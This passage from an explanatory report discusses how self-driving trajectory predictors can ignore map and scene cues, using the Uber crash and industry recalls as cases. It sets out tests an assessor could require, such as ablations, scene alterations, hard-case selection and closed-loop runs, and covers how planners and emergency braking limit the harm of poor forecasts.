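| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

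Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no forecast put her in the car's path. The system normally limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, roughly the test car's speed, needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The first forecast of a conflict therefore came too late for a normal stop.

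In this crash, the system repeatedly discarded motion cues and fell back on assumptions about what vehicles and bicycles do in a lane, so it is not an example of a predictor relying too heavily on motion. A constant-velocity forecast based on an unbroken track would probably have shown much earlier that she was crossing the road. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history. The company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber had made many other changes too, so this doesn't show how much the tracking history alone would have helped.

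Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, named prediction as a factor in its 2022 and 2023 recalls, as did Waymo in a 2024 recall over a towed vehicle. These recalls alone don't show that the shortcut found in research models was to blame. A predictor could produce the same wrong predicted path because it ignored the scene, misread it, or received faulty tracking data.

### Research models and production models

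Companies don't publish the predictors they run on the road, so the research findings may not apply to those predictors. Abdel Madjid and colleagues write that it is hard to determine which algorithms companies actually use. They report from public descriptions that Tesla forecasts from camera images with an end-to-end network, Waymo has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, combines learned forecasts with rules.

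These designs could reduce the problem. For instance, rules that tie forecasts to the lanes make the map harder to ignore, though they can fail in other ways, as Uber's assigned goals did. Companies also have far more data than the 32,186 training cases in nuScenes, and they can select recordings in which drivers change what they are doing. But more hours of ordinary driving may not help, as Codevilla and colleagues found with planners.

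Some of the research models come from self-driving companies. Waymo researchers worked on the agent-deletion study by Roelofs and colleagues, which found that MultiPath++ and Wayformer reacted to irrelevant neighbours. But the study tested single research models from 2022, and MultiPath++'s best published results come from several models combined. People outside Waymo therefore can't tell from the study how the company's cars would have reacted.

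Baidu's Apollo driving system is a partial exception. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that it has several predictors, including one for road users who don't follow lanes and one that considers possible sequences of lanes. Because Apollo is open source, outsiders can test these predictors within a complete driving system. For most other fleets, only the company or a regulator with access could run the tests.

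### Tests that an assessor could require

An assessor could ask a developer to train a second version of its predictor without the map or neighbours and report both versions' scores on the same cases. If the scores barely differed, the original's headline score would be weak evidence that it uses the scene. The developer would need to train each version several times to separate a real gap from variation between training runs. Even then, a small gap could mean that the predictor ignores the scene, that it misuses it, or that the test cases are too easy.

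Scores on hard cases would help with that last problem. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, describe ways to select such cases, for example by the type of manoeuvre, the place, or how close the road users came to a collision. The choice matters because a case can be hard to predict without being important to the self-driving car. For example, a Kalman filter may wrongly predict the path of a distant car that suddenly turns into a driveway, but the turn may have no effect on the self-driving car's plan.

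Bouzidi and colleagues instead selected scenes by how close together in time two road users would reach the point where their paths meet. For example, a self-driving car 40 metres from that point at 10 metres per second would arrive after 4 seconds, and another car 30 metres away at 6 metres per second would arrive after 5 seconds, a difference of 1 second. They kept scenes where this difference fell to 3 seconds or less. An assessor could combine the two methods to look for cases that are both difficult to extrapolate and relevant to the plan.

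Hard cases are scarce, which limits how much we can conclude from a good score. If a predictor made no serious error in 90 independent cases, its rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases without a serious error. Hagenus and colleagues also point out that most driving data come from the United States, Western Europe and East Asia, so a predictor could score well in tests and still fail on roads elsewhere.

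Liu and colleagues propose a stricter scheme, in which a predictor has to perform well with and without a map, at four levels of traffic density, and on both straight and curved roads. Separate scores for these conditions can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. But none of the conditions requires a predictor to respond correctly to a stop line or a blocked lane, so a good blind model might pass.

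An assessor can test this more directly by changing the scene, provided they know how the forecasts should respond. Roelofs and colleagues have published their labels for the Waymo data, so an assessor could already use them to delete irrelevant road users and check that the forecasts stay the same. When a change is relevant, the true path is unknown, but the assessor can check the forecasts against a rule. For example, if a stationary lorry is placed across the lane, no likely forecast should pass through it.

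The deletion test and the lorry test, used together, would catch both neglect and some forms of misuse. They would miss errors in kinds of scene that nobody thought to alter, and they could fail a sound predictor if the altered scene looked unlike real traffic. Developers could also train on published tests, so an assessor would need to keep some scenes secret.

Closed-loop runs would catch slow predictors, unstable forecasts and unnecessary braking. They might completely miss a predictor's neglect of the scene if better forecasts barely change the results with the chosen planner or simulator, as with PDM-Closed in nuPlan. An assessor can check for this by running the same planner with blind forecasts, the developer's forecasts and perfect forecasts. If the planner does little better with perfect forecasts than with blind ones, the assessor can't tell from the test whether the predictor uses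 the scene, and needs harder scenes or a different planner.

A single final score would not be enough for these runs either. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* reports that the rate at which planned paths intersected something rose from 1.2% at the first predicted point to 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, then dropped to 3.5% at the end. Checking only the end point would have missed most of these conflicts. It could also miss a forecast that passes through a parked car and then returns to its lane.

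### How much a planner can absorb

A good planner can limit the harm of a poor forecast. Most planners update their plans many times a second, so they can respond soon after a car's motion shows that it is braking. Suppose a self-driving car is following another at 15 metres per second when the car in front starts to brake. If the self-driving car brakes just as hard but half a second later, the gap between them shrinks by 7.5 metres. A planner that keeps a larger gap than this can avoid a collision even if its predictor never anticipates braking.

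A self-driving car turning across traffic has less room for error. If an approaching car slows down for a speed hump, a predictor that extrapolates the slowing may forecast a stop, and the self-driving car may pull out. By the time the motion cues show that the other car isn't stopping, the self-driving car may already be in its path. A predictor that uses the map to recognise the speed hump is much more useful here than one that corrects itself quickly.

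Planning for several possible futures gives further protection. In tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the contingency planner had collisions in 2 to 8% of scenes, compared with 10 to 18% for the planner that used a single path. Even with the physics predictor, which apparently gave the contingency planner six simple possibilities, including moderate and strong braking, the rate fell from 18% to 4%. But the car drove more slowly, averaging 7.9 to 8.6 metres per second with the contingency planner and 8.9 to 9.6 with the other. A contingency planner also can't prepare for a future that is missing from the forecasts.

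The last protection is emergency braking that doesn't depend on a long forecast. This protection was missing in the Uber crash. According to NTSB documents, the system suppressed planned braking for one second when it detected an emergency, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only warn the operator and slow gradually. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was inactive during the test, and the operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.
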